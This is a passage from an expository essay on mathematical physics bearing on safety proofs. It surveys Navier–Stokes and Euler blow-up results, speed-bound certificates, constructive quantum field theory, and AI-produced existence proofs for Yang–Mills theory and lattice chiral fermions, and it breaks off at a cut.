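In two dimensions, a smooth flow under a smooth force stays smooth forever, because nothing in the flow amplifies vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. The flow carries vorticity around, and viscosity spreads it out. But *Finite-time blow-up for the forced 2D Navier-Stokes equations* (Gazzola, 2026) gives examples in which a force that is too irregular in time causes blow-up.

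In three dimensions, the flow can stretch a vortex along its axis, which makes it narrower and faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. The energy balance does little to prevent this. If $u(x,t)$ is a solution without a force, then so is

$$\lambda\,u(\lambda x,\lambda^2t)$$

for any $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, this is the same flow at a tenth of the size and ten times the speed, and it has only a tenth of the energy. A flow could therefore concentrate into smaller and smaller regions without ever running short of energy. The mathematician Terence Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, made this obstacle precise. Tao modified the quadratic term so that it still obeyed the energy balance and essentially all the standard estimates, and then constructed a solution that blows up. No proof that used only those properties could have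 shown that the true equations stay smooth.

**Weak solutions.** A weak solution satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations after they are multiplied by a smooth test function and integrated. This moves the derivatives onto the test function, so the solution itself need not be differentiable. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that every starting flow with finite energy has a weak solution that lasts for all time and whose energy never exceeds what the energy balance allows, now called a Leray–Hopf solution. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later proved that the points where a suitable weak solution fails to be smooth, if there are any, are too sparse to fill even a curve in space and time.

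Weak solutions are not always unique, however. Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol proved this for weak solutions that have finite energy but need not satisfy Leray's energy limit. In some of their solutions, still water starts to move with nothing pushing it. A safety proof that covered every such solution would have to allow for this, so it could prove very little.

Leray's energy limit excludes that example, but it doesn't restore uniqueness in general. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo found two different Leray–Hopf solutions that start from rest under the same force, although their force is infinite at the starting moment. Their method uses a flow that spreads out from a point, keeping its shape while its size grows like $\sqrt{t}$. If the shape is unstable, a disturbance can grow from zero like $t^a$ for some positive $a$, so the disturbed and undisturbed flows have the same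 starting data. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) gives a computer-assisted proof of non-uniqueness through the same kind of instability.

Cheskidov, Dai and Palasek (2025) proved in *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* that every smooth starting flow has a solution that becomes infinite at one instant and is smooth at all other times. A well-behaved solution can exist alongside this one, so the result does not mean that every ordinary smooth flow breaks down.

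Blow-up is easier to find in the Euler equations, which omit viscosity. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a cylinder of fluid whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and the flow appeared to blow up at the wall. In 2022, Jiajie Chen and Hou proved that such a blow-up occurs. The flow near the wall has a nearly self-similar pattern, which looks the same at later times except for a change of scale. This let them study the flow before the singularity and infer what would happen at it (Quanta Magazine, 2022). They computed an approximate pattern, bounded its error rigorously, and proved that a true solution stays close to it until the blow-up.

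That proof needed a wall. Tarek Elgindi had found a blow-up without one in 2019, but from starting data that were not smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa needed neither walls nor computers. They added smaller and smaller ripples to a flow, and Tao (2026) describes how the large-scale motion amplifies each set of ripples until that set dominates, just in time for the next one. The drawback was that their construction needed an outside force, which lost its smoothness when they combined infinitely many sets. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits this work as the basis of the breakthroughs that followed in September 2026.

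### The proof of September 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000 for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. In statements A and B, smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a box that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, which cover the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no smooth solution that lasts forever. C is not the exact opposite of A, because C allows a force and A does not.

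OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. The fluid starts at rest and flows smoothly until time $t=1$. Its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1.

Any flow of constant volume satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if the force $f$ is defined as whatever is left over after adding up the other terms. So it is easy to find a force that makes a fluid blow up if the force itself may become infinite. It is hard to find a flow whose velocity becomes infinite while $f$ stays smooth, because the individual terms in the equation have to become infinite and still cancel almost perfectly.

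OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals inward, which carries angular momentum towards the axis and makes the core spin faster, and then escapes upward and downward. If $\tau = 1-t$ is the time remaining, the core changes as follows, where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100:

| Property of the core | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Radius | $\tau^{1/2}$ |
| Height | $\tau^{1/2-h}$ |
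| Speed | $\tau^{-1/2-h}$ |
| Kinetic energy | $\tau^{1/2-3h}$ |

The core becomes a thinner and thinner column. Its speed goes to infinity, but it shrinks so quickly that its energy goes to zero.

The core and the calmer fluid far outside it satisfy the equations well enough, but the ring-shaped region between them does not. Maintaining the flow there would take an outside force that becomes infinite at $t=1$. The construction supplies this force from the fluid's own motion, by filling the region with small rippling pulses. The velocity of the ripples averages to zero around each ring, but the momentum they carry does not. If the fluid moving outward spins a little faster than average and the fluid moving inward spins a little slower, angular momentum flows outward overall. Two families of pulses, at different angles, carry exactly the momentum that the main flow lacks.

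The outside force only has to start each pulse, with an exponentially small push. Shear in the main flow then makes the pulse grow, and viscosity eventually damps it out. New pulses form at ever smaller scales as the blow-up approaches, and an infinite series of corrections removes the remaining errors. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) later gave a self-contained version that replaces the infinite series with a finite construction.

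OpenAI assigned the four Clay statements to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. People at OpenAI moved agents over from other problems when this one began to look promising, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean.

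*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines. The Lean version establishes the theorem, but not every step of the written paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds intermediate results that don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five. The difference does not affect the final theorem, but it would matter to anyone reusing the estimate in another proof, since Lean has checked only the weaker form.

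The announcement came twelve hours after Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The two had developed drafts with OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's system had benefited from those drafts. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified usage data helped improve its models.

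### Blow-up without a force

OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* answered this question for the Euler equations at the same time. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a smooth starting flow, confined to a bounded region and with no walls, that blows up without such a force.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of a singularity in the full Navier–Stokes equations without a force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats its shape at a sequence of shrinking scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Earlier theorems had ruled out the simplest candidates, which keep one shape and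 shrink continuously, if they satisfy natural conditions on their size.

The Lean library for this proof has about 600,000 lines, but when Liu wrote in November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part, so outsiders could not rerun the whole proof. The result with a force is therefore currently easier for others to check. A safety proof has to guard against blow-up in either case.

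### What a safety proof has to rule out

Real water never reaches infinite speed. In OpenAI's vortex, the speed of the core multiplied by its radius stays close to the viscosity. When the core of a water vortex reaches the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, its radius is therefore about 0.7 nanometres, the width of two or three water molecules. The blow-up is then less than a trillionth of a second away. In air, the radius at the speed of sound would be about 44 nanometres, less than the average distance a molecule travels between collisions.

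These estimates leave out the constants in the construction, which could be large. If they are, the fluid reaches the speed of sound while the core is still much wider than a molecule, and the assumption of constant density fails first. Whether or not the constants are large, the equations stop describing the fluid before any quantity becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine reports that the result has no immediate practical consequences.

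If a flow blows up before time $T$, no smooth solution lasts until $T$, so a theorem about all such solutions is vacuously true, like one about Painlevé's rod in the case without solutions. Weak solutions avoid this problem because they continue past the blow-up, and in some cases they remain unique. *Blow-up and uniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to forced Navier-Stokes equations* (Galdi and Gazzola, 2026) constructs forced flows that blow up infinitely many times within a finite period and still have only one Leray–Hopf solution. But nobody can assume uniqueness in general, and even a unique solution isn't a good description of water if its speeds become infinite.

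Limiting the outside force is not a dependable way to prevent blow-up, so the certificate needs a condition on the flow. Lei and Ren proved that a smooth flow can blow up under a force that is arbitrarily weak at every point. They restart the vortex shortly before its blow-up, when the force near it has almost vanished, and rescale it to a larger size, so the starting flow is not at rest. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) shows that even for a fluid initially at rest, forces that cause blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force, if the measure of closeness gives too little weight to fine ripples. When a fluid can blow up with no force at all, no limit on the force is enough by itself.

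**A bound on the speed.** Around 1960, Giovanni Prodi and James Serrin found conditions on a fluid's speed that guarantee a smooth and unique solution. In the simplest case, a Leray–Hopf solution in infinite space or a periodic box starts from smooth data under a smooth force, and its speed never exceeds some number $M$ up to time $T$. The solution is then smooth up to $T$, and until then it is the only Leray–Hopf solution with the same starting data and force.

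Uniqueness follows from subtracting one solution from the other, as with Maxwell's equations. Let $w$ be the difference, and let $E = \int|w|^2$. The same calculation as for the energy balance gives

$$\frac12\frac{dE}{dt} \;\le\; -\nu\int|\nabla w|^2 + M\int|w|\,|\nabla w| \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{4\nu}\,E.$$

The last step holds because $M|w||\nabla w|$ is at most $\nu|\nabla w|^2 + M^2|w|^2/(4\nu)$, so the viscous term absorbs the part with derivatives. If the two solutions agree at the start, the inequality implies that $E$ stays zero. The proof of smoothness uses the same idea. As long as the speed is bounded, the quadratic term is too weak to overcome viscosity at small scales.

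The theorem still holds if the speed is unbounded, as long as the square of the maximum speed has a finite integral over time. In OpenAI's vortex that square grows like $\tau^{-1-2h}$, so its integral is infinite, as the theorem requires.

A bound $M$ on the fluid's speed can rule out blow-up and also helps keep the model realistic. If $M$ is a tenth of the speed of sound, the motion changes the density by only about half a percent, so treating the density as constant is reasonable.

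**Computing the bound.** To establish that the speed stays below $M$, the certificate needs an enclosure of the true flow, which might blow up while a simulated one does not. In 2007, Sergei Chernyshenko, Peter Constantin, James Robinson and Edriss Titi showed that a sufficiently accurate computation can settle the matter. Let $D$ measure the difference between the computed flow and the true one, including their first few derivatives. In simplified form, their kind of argument rests on an inequality

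$$\frac{dD}{dt} \;\le\; A\,D + B\,D^2 + \rho.$$

Here $A$ is a number that depends on the computed flow, $B$ is a known constant, and $\rho$ is a bound on how badly the computed flow fails to satisfy the equations. The $D^2$ term could produce a blow-up. But while $D$ is below $1/B$, that term is no larger than $D$, and if the two flows start out equal,

$$D(t) \;\le\; \rho\,\frac{e^{(A+1)t}-1}{A+1}.$$

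If the right-hand side is still below $1/B$ at time $T$, then $D$ never reaches $1/B$. The true flow therefore stays close to the computed one and cannot blow up, so it is smooth and unique up to $T$. Its speed is at most that of the computed flow plus a known error.

The method is limited by the exponential factor $e^{(A+1)T}$. With $A = 10$ per second, this factor is about 60,000 after one second, and a careful computation might be accurate enough to handle that. After ten seconds it is about $10^{48}$, and no practical simulation of a three-dimensional flow is that accurate. The method suits slow flows and short times. Sharper estimates extend it somewhat, but not to an hour of turbulence in a pipe.

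**Certificates that need only energy.** Some safety specifications do not depend on whether the flow is smooth. Every Leray–Hopf solution obeys the limit on energy, even if it blows up or is not unique, so a proof that only needs to bound the total energy of moving water can cover all these solutions at once. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* already contains complete, kernel-checkable proofs of the necessary existence theorem for infinite space and for a periodic box, though neither setting includes the walls and free surface of a real tank. Apart from the margin for waves, the tank certificate assumes even less about the flow.

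## Existence theorems for quantum fields

Kato's theorem does not cover light, very fast particles, or the forces inside a nucleus. Physicists describe these with quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and treats particles as excitations of fields that fill space. Its best-tested part is quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and charged particles, which predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. But for decades nobody could prove that any quantum field theory with interacting particles exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI produced a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force.

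### Why the most accurate theories had no definition

In classical physics, a field has one history, which the equations of motion determine. In quantum field theory, every conceivable history contributes. Richard Feynman's path integral gives the predicted average of a measurable quantity $O$ as

$$\langle O\rangle = \frac{\int O(\varphi)\,e^{iS(\varphi)/\hbar}\,D\varphi}{\int e^{iS(\varphi)/\hbar}\,D\varphi}.$$

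Here $S(\varphi)$ is the action, a number that the classical theory assigns to the history $\varphi$, and $D\varphi$ is supposed to mean "add up over all histories". Physicists usually replace the time $t$ by an imaginary time $-i\tau$, which turns the weight into $e^{-S/\hbar}$. In the simplest theories every weight is then positive, and the formula looks like an average over random fields. The standard example of an interacting theory, called $\varphi^4$ theory, has a single field with the action

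$$S(\varphi)=\int\Big(\tfrac12|\nabla\varphi|^2+\tfrac12 m^2\varphi^2+\lambda\varphi^4\Big)\,d^dx,$$

in units where $\hbar$ and the speed of light equal 1. The number of spacetime dimensions is $d$, the constant $m$ sets the mass of the particles, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of their interaction.

By itself, $D\varphi$ has no mathematical meaning. Summing over all histories requires a notion of volume in an infinite-dimensional space, where a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. If the small balls all have the same positive volume, the big ball has infinite volume, and if they have zero volume, so does the whole space.

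When $\lambda = 0$, $e^{-S}D\varphi$ is well defined as a probability distribution, even though $D\varphi$ alone is not. But a typical field drawn from that distribution is so rough that it has no definite value at any point, so $\varphi^4$ is undefined too. On a grid with spacing $a$ in four dimensions, the average of $\varphi^2$ at a point grows like $1/a^2$ as $a$ shrinks.

Physicists handle these infinities by renormalization, which lets the constants in the action depend on the grid spacing. To a first approximation, the interaction adds $12\lambda\langle\varphi^2\rangle$ to the squared mass that an experiment would measure, so the $m^2$ in the action has to be the measured value minus this amount. As the spacing shrinks to zero, $m^2$ goes to minus infinity while the measured mass stays fixed. The recipe works extremely well, but it doesn't prove that the whole path integral converges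 as the spacing goes to zero.

**Series that diverge.** Most predictions come from perturbation theory, which expands the answer in powers of the interaction strength. An ordinary integral shows what can go wrong:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x^2/2-\lambda x^4}\,dx \;\sim\; 1-3\lambda+\tfrac{105}{2}\lambda^2-\tfrac{3465}{2}\lambda^3+\dots$$

For every positive $\lambda$, the integral is finite but its power series in $\lambda$ diverges. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the terms shrink through the seventh power, and their sum to that point is 0.974, correct to three decimals. The terms then grow, and the $\lambda^{20}$ term is larger than 3.

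In 1952, Freeman Dyson gave a physical argument that the series of QED diverges too. If it converged for a small positive interaction strength, it would also converge for a small negative one. But with a negative strength, like charges would attract, and empty space could release unlimited energy by producing particles and sorting them into clumps, so Dyson concluded that the series can't converge. The interaction strength in QED is about 1/137, so by a common estimate the terms should keep shrinking until roughly the 137th power. Physicists have calculated the first five terms for the electron's magnetism, and the fifth involves 12,672 diagrams.

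In the toy integral, the error from cutting the series short is always smaller than the first term left out, so a proof could use the series even though it diverges. QED has no such bound, because nobody has defined the quantity that its series is supposed to approximate.

### The axioms

In the 1950s, Arthur Wightman set out to state what a quantum field theory would have to be, whatever method someone used to build it. In words, the Wightman axioms are:

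- The possible states form a Hilbert space, the kind of space that contains the wave functions of ordinary quantum mechanics. The shifts, rotations and changes of speed in special relativity act on it without changing any probability.
- The energy is never negative, and exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to every observer.
- Averaging a field over a small region of spacetime gives an operator on the states. Applying such operators to the vacuum can bring one as close as desired to any state.
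- Measurements in two regions do not affect each other if light has no time to travel between them.

A theory that satisfies these axioms has a self-adjoint Hamiltonian, which determines how every state evolves in time and so provides the law $f$ that a Level 4 world model needs.

Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found an equivalent starting point in the 1970s that is often easier to work with. Their axioms concern averages of products of fields in imaginary time, where time behaves like another direction of space. The averages must stay the same under rotations of this space and under reordering of the fields. They must split into separate factors when groups of points move far apart, and they must not grow too fast. The remaining axiom is reflection positivity:

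$$\langle (\Theta F)\,F\rangle \;\ge\; 0$$

for every quantity $F$ that depends only on the field at positive times, where $\Theta$ reflects time and takes the complex conjugate. This condition guarantees that no probability in the resulting theory is negative. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that if all the conditions hold, one can turn imaginary time back into real time and obtain a theory that satisfies Wightman's axioms.

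### Two and three dimensions

Constructive field theory is the branch of mathematics that tries to build theories satisfying these axioms. Its first successes were in imaginary worlds with fewer dimensions, where the interaction of $\varphi^4$ theory fades at short distances:

| Spacetime dimensions | Average of $\varphi^2$ on a grid of spacing $a$ | Strength of the interaction at distance $\ell$ |
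|---|---|---|
| 2 | grows like $\log(1/a)$ | $\lambda\ell^2$ |
| 3 | grows like $1/a$ | $\lambda\ell$ |
| 4 | grows like $1/a^2$ | $\lambda$, with slow logarithmic changes |

In two dimensions, renormalization only has to replace $\varphi^4$ by $\varphi^4-6c\,\varphi^2+3c^2$, where $c$ is the average of $\varphi^2$ without the interaction. Since $c$ goes to infinity, one might fear that the new expression can become so negative that the weights $e^{-S}$ explode. But it equals

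$$(\varphi^2-3c)^2-6c^2,$$

so it is never below $-6c^2$, and $c$ grows only logarithmically. In 1966, Edward Nelson showed that fields that come near this lower limit are so rare that the average weight stays finite.

James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe built the two-dimensional theory from the late 1960s onwards. In 1974, they and Thomas Spencer proved that when the interaction is weak, the theory satisfies all of Wightman's axioms and has a mass gap, meaning that the lowest energy above the vacuum is strictly positive. Glimm and Jaffe also proved the main bound in three dimensions, and two other pairs of mathematicians completed that construction in 1976. In two dimensions, Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Jacques Magnen and Roland Sénéor proved that the divergent perturbation series determines the exact answer through Borel summation.

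Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, notes in *Formalization of QFT?* that theories of this class are basically statistical mechanics and match none of the fundamental theories in physics. He adds that in four or more dimensions, only theories without interactions result.

### Why the simplest theory fails in four dimensions

Perturbation theory suggests a reason. In four dimensions, the strength of the interaction at a distance $\ell$ follows approximately from the strength at the grid spacing:

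$$\frac{1}{\lambda(\ell)} \;=\; \frac{1}{\lambda(a)}+\frac{9}{2\pi^2}\,\log\frac{\ell}{a}.$$

However large $\lambda(a)$ is, $\lambda(\ell)$ must be smaller than $2\pi^2/(9\log(\ell/a))$. This bound goes to zero as the spacing $a$ shrinks, so the particles do not interact in the continuum limit. Physicists call such a theory trivial.

This was only a plausible argument, because perturbation theory is unreliable when $\lambda(a)$ is large. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin supplied a proof in 2021. They studied the quantity

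$$U = \langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle-\langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\rangle\langle\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle-\langle\varphi_1\varphi_3\rangle\langle\varphi_2\varphi_4\rangle-\langle\varphi_1\varphi_4\rangle\langle\varphi_2\varphi_3\rangle,$$

where $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_4$ are the values of the field at four points. It is zero if the particles do not interact. They rewrote the averages as sums over random paths that connect the points, and the size of $U$ is then limited by the chance that two of the paths meet. A random path fills space roughly as a two-dimensional surface does. In more than four dimensions, two such surfaces easily miss each other, which is how Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had proved triviality there in the early 1980s. Four is the borderline case. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved that the chance of an interaction still goes to zero there, though only as fast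 as a power of a logarithm.

The theorem covers continuum limits of the standard lattice version of $\varphi^4$ theory with one field. The Higgs field, which gives electrons and other particles their mass, has four components and interacts with other fields, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, though physicists expect it to have the same difficulty.

Physicists expect that QED by itself has no interacting continuum limit either. If the electron is the only charged particle, the first approximation for the interaction strength becomes infinite at about $10^{277}$ billion electronvolts, which suggests that no such limit exists. This energy is far above the roughly $10^{19}$ billion electronvolts at which quantum gravity should matter, so the problem has no effect on any experiment. If they are right, QED's famous predictions belong to a theory that works only down to some shortest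 distance.

### The Yang–Mills proof

In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills generalized electromagnetism to fields whose values are matrices. The strength of such a field is

$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu-\partial_\nu A_\mu+A_\mu A_\nu-A_\nu A_\mu.$$

In electromagnetism, the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the last two terms cancel. In Yang–Mills theory those terms don't cancel, and the field acts on itself. The gluons that hold a proton together therefore attract one another, while two light beams pass through each other almost undisturbed. Physicists call the theory pure when it contains these force carriers but no matter particles such as quarks.

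Yang–Mills theory has a big advantage over $\varphi^4$ theory and QED. David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered in 1973 that its interaction becomes weaker at short distances, a property known as asymptotic freedom. For matrices of size $N$, the approximate formula is

$$\frac{1}{g^2(a)} = \frac{11N}{24\pi^2}\,\log\frac{1}{a\Lambda},$$

where $g(a)$ is the interaction strength at spacing $a$ and $\Lambda$ is a fixed energy scale. As $a$ goes to zero, so does $g(a)$. The smallest scales, which ruin the other theories, are the ones where this theory is closest to having no interaction at all.

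In the 1980s, Tadeusz Bałaban used this property to prove bounds for Yang–Mills theory on a grid. He grouped the grid into small blocks, averaged the field over each block and integrated over the finer detail, which left a similar theory on a coarser grid with a slightly stronger interaction. He repeated this step until the blocks reached a fixed physical size, proving each time that the errors stayed bounded and that unusually strong fields were rare enough to ignore. This gave upper and lower bounds on the total weight (the denominator of the path integral), after removing the expected infinite constants. The bounds hold for a periodic box, however fine the grid.

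This did not amount to a continuum theory, because Bałaban had not constructed the averages of products of fields that the axioms describe. Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem in 2000, thought that known methods could probably complete the construction in a box, but they saw no way to extend it to infinite space.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, along with results in other fields. OpenAI's models had written the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September and finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. The ordinary-language version has 1,147 pages.

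OpenAI did not publish the proof at first. It gave the material to Gross, who formed a review committee with Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, calls Jaffe a major figure in constructive field theory and says Douglas has followed this problem for twenty years. It also reports that Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem with AI and had posted their unfinished work online. According to OpenAI's timeline, its proof came before that posting.

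In its first statement, the committee credited Bałaban's ideas as among the important elements that let OpenAI reach infinite distances and prove that the continuum limit exists. In its second, dated 3 November, it reported that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The committee announced the release of the Lean proof on 9 November and put it on GitHub the next day (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*), along with a validation and an assessment.

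In their fourth statement, of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but what the theorem stated was too weak. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

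The axioms alone cannot identify a theory, because a theory of non-interacting particles also satisfies them. The Clay description therefore also requires the averages to agree at short distances with the predictions of asymptotic freedom. Without such a condition, a valid proof that "a quantum field theory exists" could be about a much simpler theory.

The committee also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. The committee's fourth statement does not list the missing names.

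**Does it solve half of the prize problem?** In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that it does not, because OpenAI's proof is a compactness argument and the Clay description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution to the existence part. A compactness argument shows that the predictions of finer and finer lattice theories stay within fixed bounds, so some sequence of them must approach a limit. However, different sequences may approach different limits. For example, 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, but its odd-numbered members are all 1 and its even-numbered members are all −1.

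The Clay description makes an exception when other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Whether OpenAI's proof qualifies for the prize therefore depends on which properties it establishes, and the committee's stronger tests count in its favour. For a safety proof, uniqueness matters more than the prize. If different sequences of grids led to different theories, a certificate would have to hold in all of them, just as it must hold for every solution when an equation has several.

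### The mass gap

The proof does not establish a mass gap, and the committee also lists confinement, the fact that quarks and gluons never appear alone, as an open problem. A classical Yang–Mills wave can have arbitrarily little energy, but experiments suggest that the quantum theory has a minimum, since the strong force has a very short range. In lattice simulations of the pure theory, the lightest particle has a mass of about 1.7 billion electronvolts, nearly twice that of a proton. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that the gap exists on a coarse grid with a strong interaction. That proof does not work in the continuum limit, which requires the interaction at the grid spacing to go to zero.

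The mass gap would be useful for computing guaranteed bounds. If the lightest particle has mass $m$, disturbances in the vacuum die away with distance $r$ roughly like $e^{-mr}$, in units where $\hbar$ and the speed of light are 1. A computer can only simulate a finite box, and the gap indicates how much error the walls of the box introduce. For a box $3 \times 10^{-15}$ metres across, with $m$ taken from simulations, $e^{-mr}$ is about $10^{-11}$. A proof that the theory exists in infinite space gives no such estimate unless the gap is also proved.

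Even with a mass gap, pure Yang–Mills theory would not describe any matter that an AI system could act on, because it has no electrons or quarks, and therefore no protons. It matters for safety proofs because four dimensions are evidently not in themselves an obstacle to proving that a quantum field theory exists.

### Quantum chromodynamics and the "completion of the Standard Model"

The Standard Model describes all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. In its announcement, OpenAI presented pure Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of a larger proof that quantum chromodynamics and a "unified completion of the Standard Model" exist. Quantum chromodynamics adds quarks to the gluons and so accounts for protons and neutrons. OpenAI dates its existence proof for quantum chromodynamics to 18 September.

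There is much less evidence for these wider results. When Douglas and colleagues released all their remaining material on 25 November, they marked every item as unassessed, listed the problems they knew of, and stressed that the release was not an endorsement. After their experience with the first theorem, it would be unwise to assume that the formal statements match the announcement.

The "completion" is apparently a theory based on the group SU(5). Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 that the three forces of the Standard Model are parts of a single force with this larger symmetry. SU(5) is attractive for an existence proof because it removes a difficulty with one part of the Standard Model, closely related to electromagnetism, which becomes stronger at short distances as QED does. In SU(5), this part belongs to an asymptotically free force. Woit guessed early on that this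 was why SU(5) was chosen, and noted that experiments ruled out SU(5) theories long ago. The simplest version predicts that protons decay much faster than the experimental limits allow.

On the day of the release, the user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a more basic criticism on Mathstodon, quoting an unnamed source who said that the construction "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model, since there's no Higgs field". The wording suggests that the quotation is from Woit, who had called the announcement a publicity stunt two weeks earlier and had suspected that the theory lacked a Higgs sector. Woit quotes the physicist Nathaniel Craig, a visiting scientist at OpenAI, who describes the result as an existence proof for the simplest unified theory that contains the Standard Model's force fields and matter particles, without mentioning a Higgs field.

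The omission matters for a world model because, in the Standard Model, the electron gets its mass from the Higgs field, and the size of an atom is inversely proportional to that mass. A theory without a Higgs field has no atoms or chemistry, so a theorem about it cannot apply to a tank of water. Adding a Higgs field would bring back the kind of interaction that Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved to be trivial in its simplest form.

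### The Standard Model on a grid

A more modest aim is to define the Standard Model on a grid and leave the continuum limit for later. Until recently, the weak force made even this impossible. Matter particles such as electrons and quarks, called fermions, come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the weak force treats the two differently. Physicists call a theory with this asymmetry chiral.

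On a grid with spacing $a$, the natural replacement for the momentum $p$ of a fermion is $\sin(pa)/a$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. But it is zero at $p=\pi/a$ as well as at $p=0$, and its slope there is reversed, so the grid contains a second particle of the opposite handedness. In four dimensions, each fermion turns into sixteen, eight of each handedness. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that under natural assumptions no grid formula avoids this problem.

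Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger got around the theorem in the 1990s with a construction called overlap fermions, which keeps only the desired particles. The construction does not determine the phase (the angle of a complex number) with which each configuration of the force fields counts in the path integral. Martin Lüscher solved this problem for forces like electromagnetism in 1998. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, October 2026) extended his solution to a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. Craig proposed the strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the work on the detailed proof.

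Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, explains how the construction works and gives a simpler variant. Both versions allow only force fields that are nearly flat around each smallest square of the grid. One can fill in such a field smoothly between the grid points, and Craig then defines the phase by comparing fermions on finer and finer grids inside the same smooth field. Witten skips the lattice fermions and puts continuum fermions into the smooth field directly. The path integral becomes

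$$Z=\int \prod_{\text{links}} dU\; e^{-I}\;|\det \mathcal D|\;e^{-i\pi\eta},$$

where $U$ is the force field on each link of the grid and $I$ is its action. The factor $|\det\mathcal D|$ is the size of the fermions' contribution, and $\eta$ is a number that determines its phase, which comes from extending the field into a fifth dimension. Witten's formula is for fields without topological twists, and the paper gives a modified version for the rest. It works for any force of this type whose fermions satisfy the usual consistency conditions.

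A computer could in principle evaluate the formula, but not by Monte Carlo sampling, the usual method in lattice physics. That method picks field configurations at random with a probability proportional to their weight. The factor $e^{-i\pi\eta}$ makes the weights complex, so they cannot be used as probabilities.

*Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes Craig's account, which presents the lattice construction only as a candidate definition. Craig has not shown that the construction has reflection positivity, and according to Woit, a newer preprint argues that constructions of this kind cannot have it at a finite grid spacing. Without reflection positivity, real-time probabilities are not guaranteed to be non-negative. In *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), Woit calls the work a modest advance over Lüscher's that is still far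 from a full definition in the continuum.

### What a finite lattice can support

Physicists rarely wait for a continuum limit. If the grid has finitely many points, the path integral is an ordinary integral over finitely many variables. For pure Yang–Mills theory, Kenneth Wilson wrote it down in 1974:

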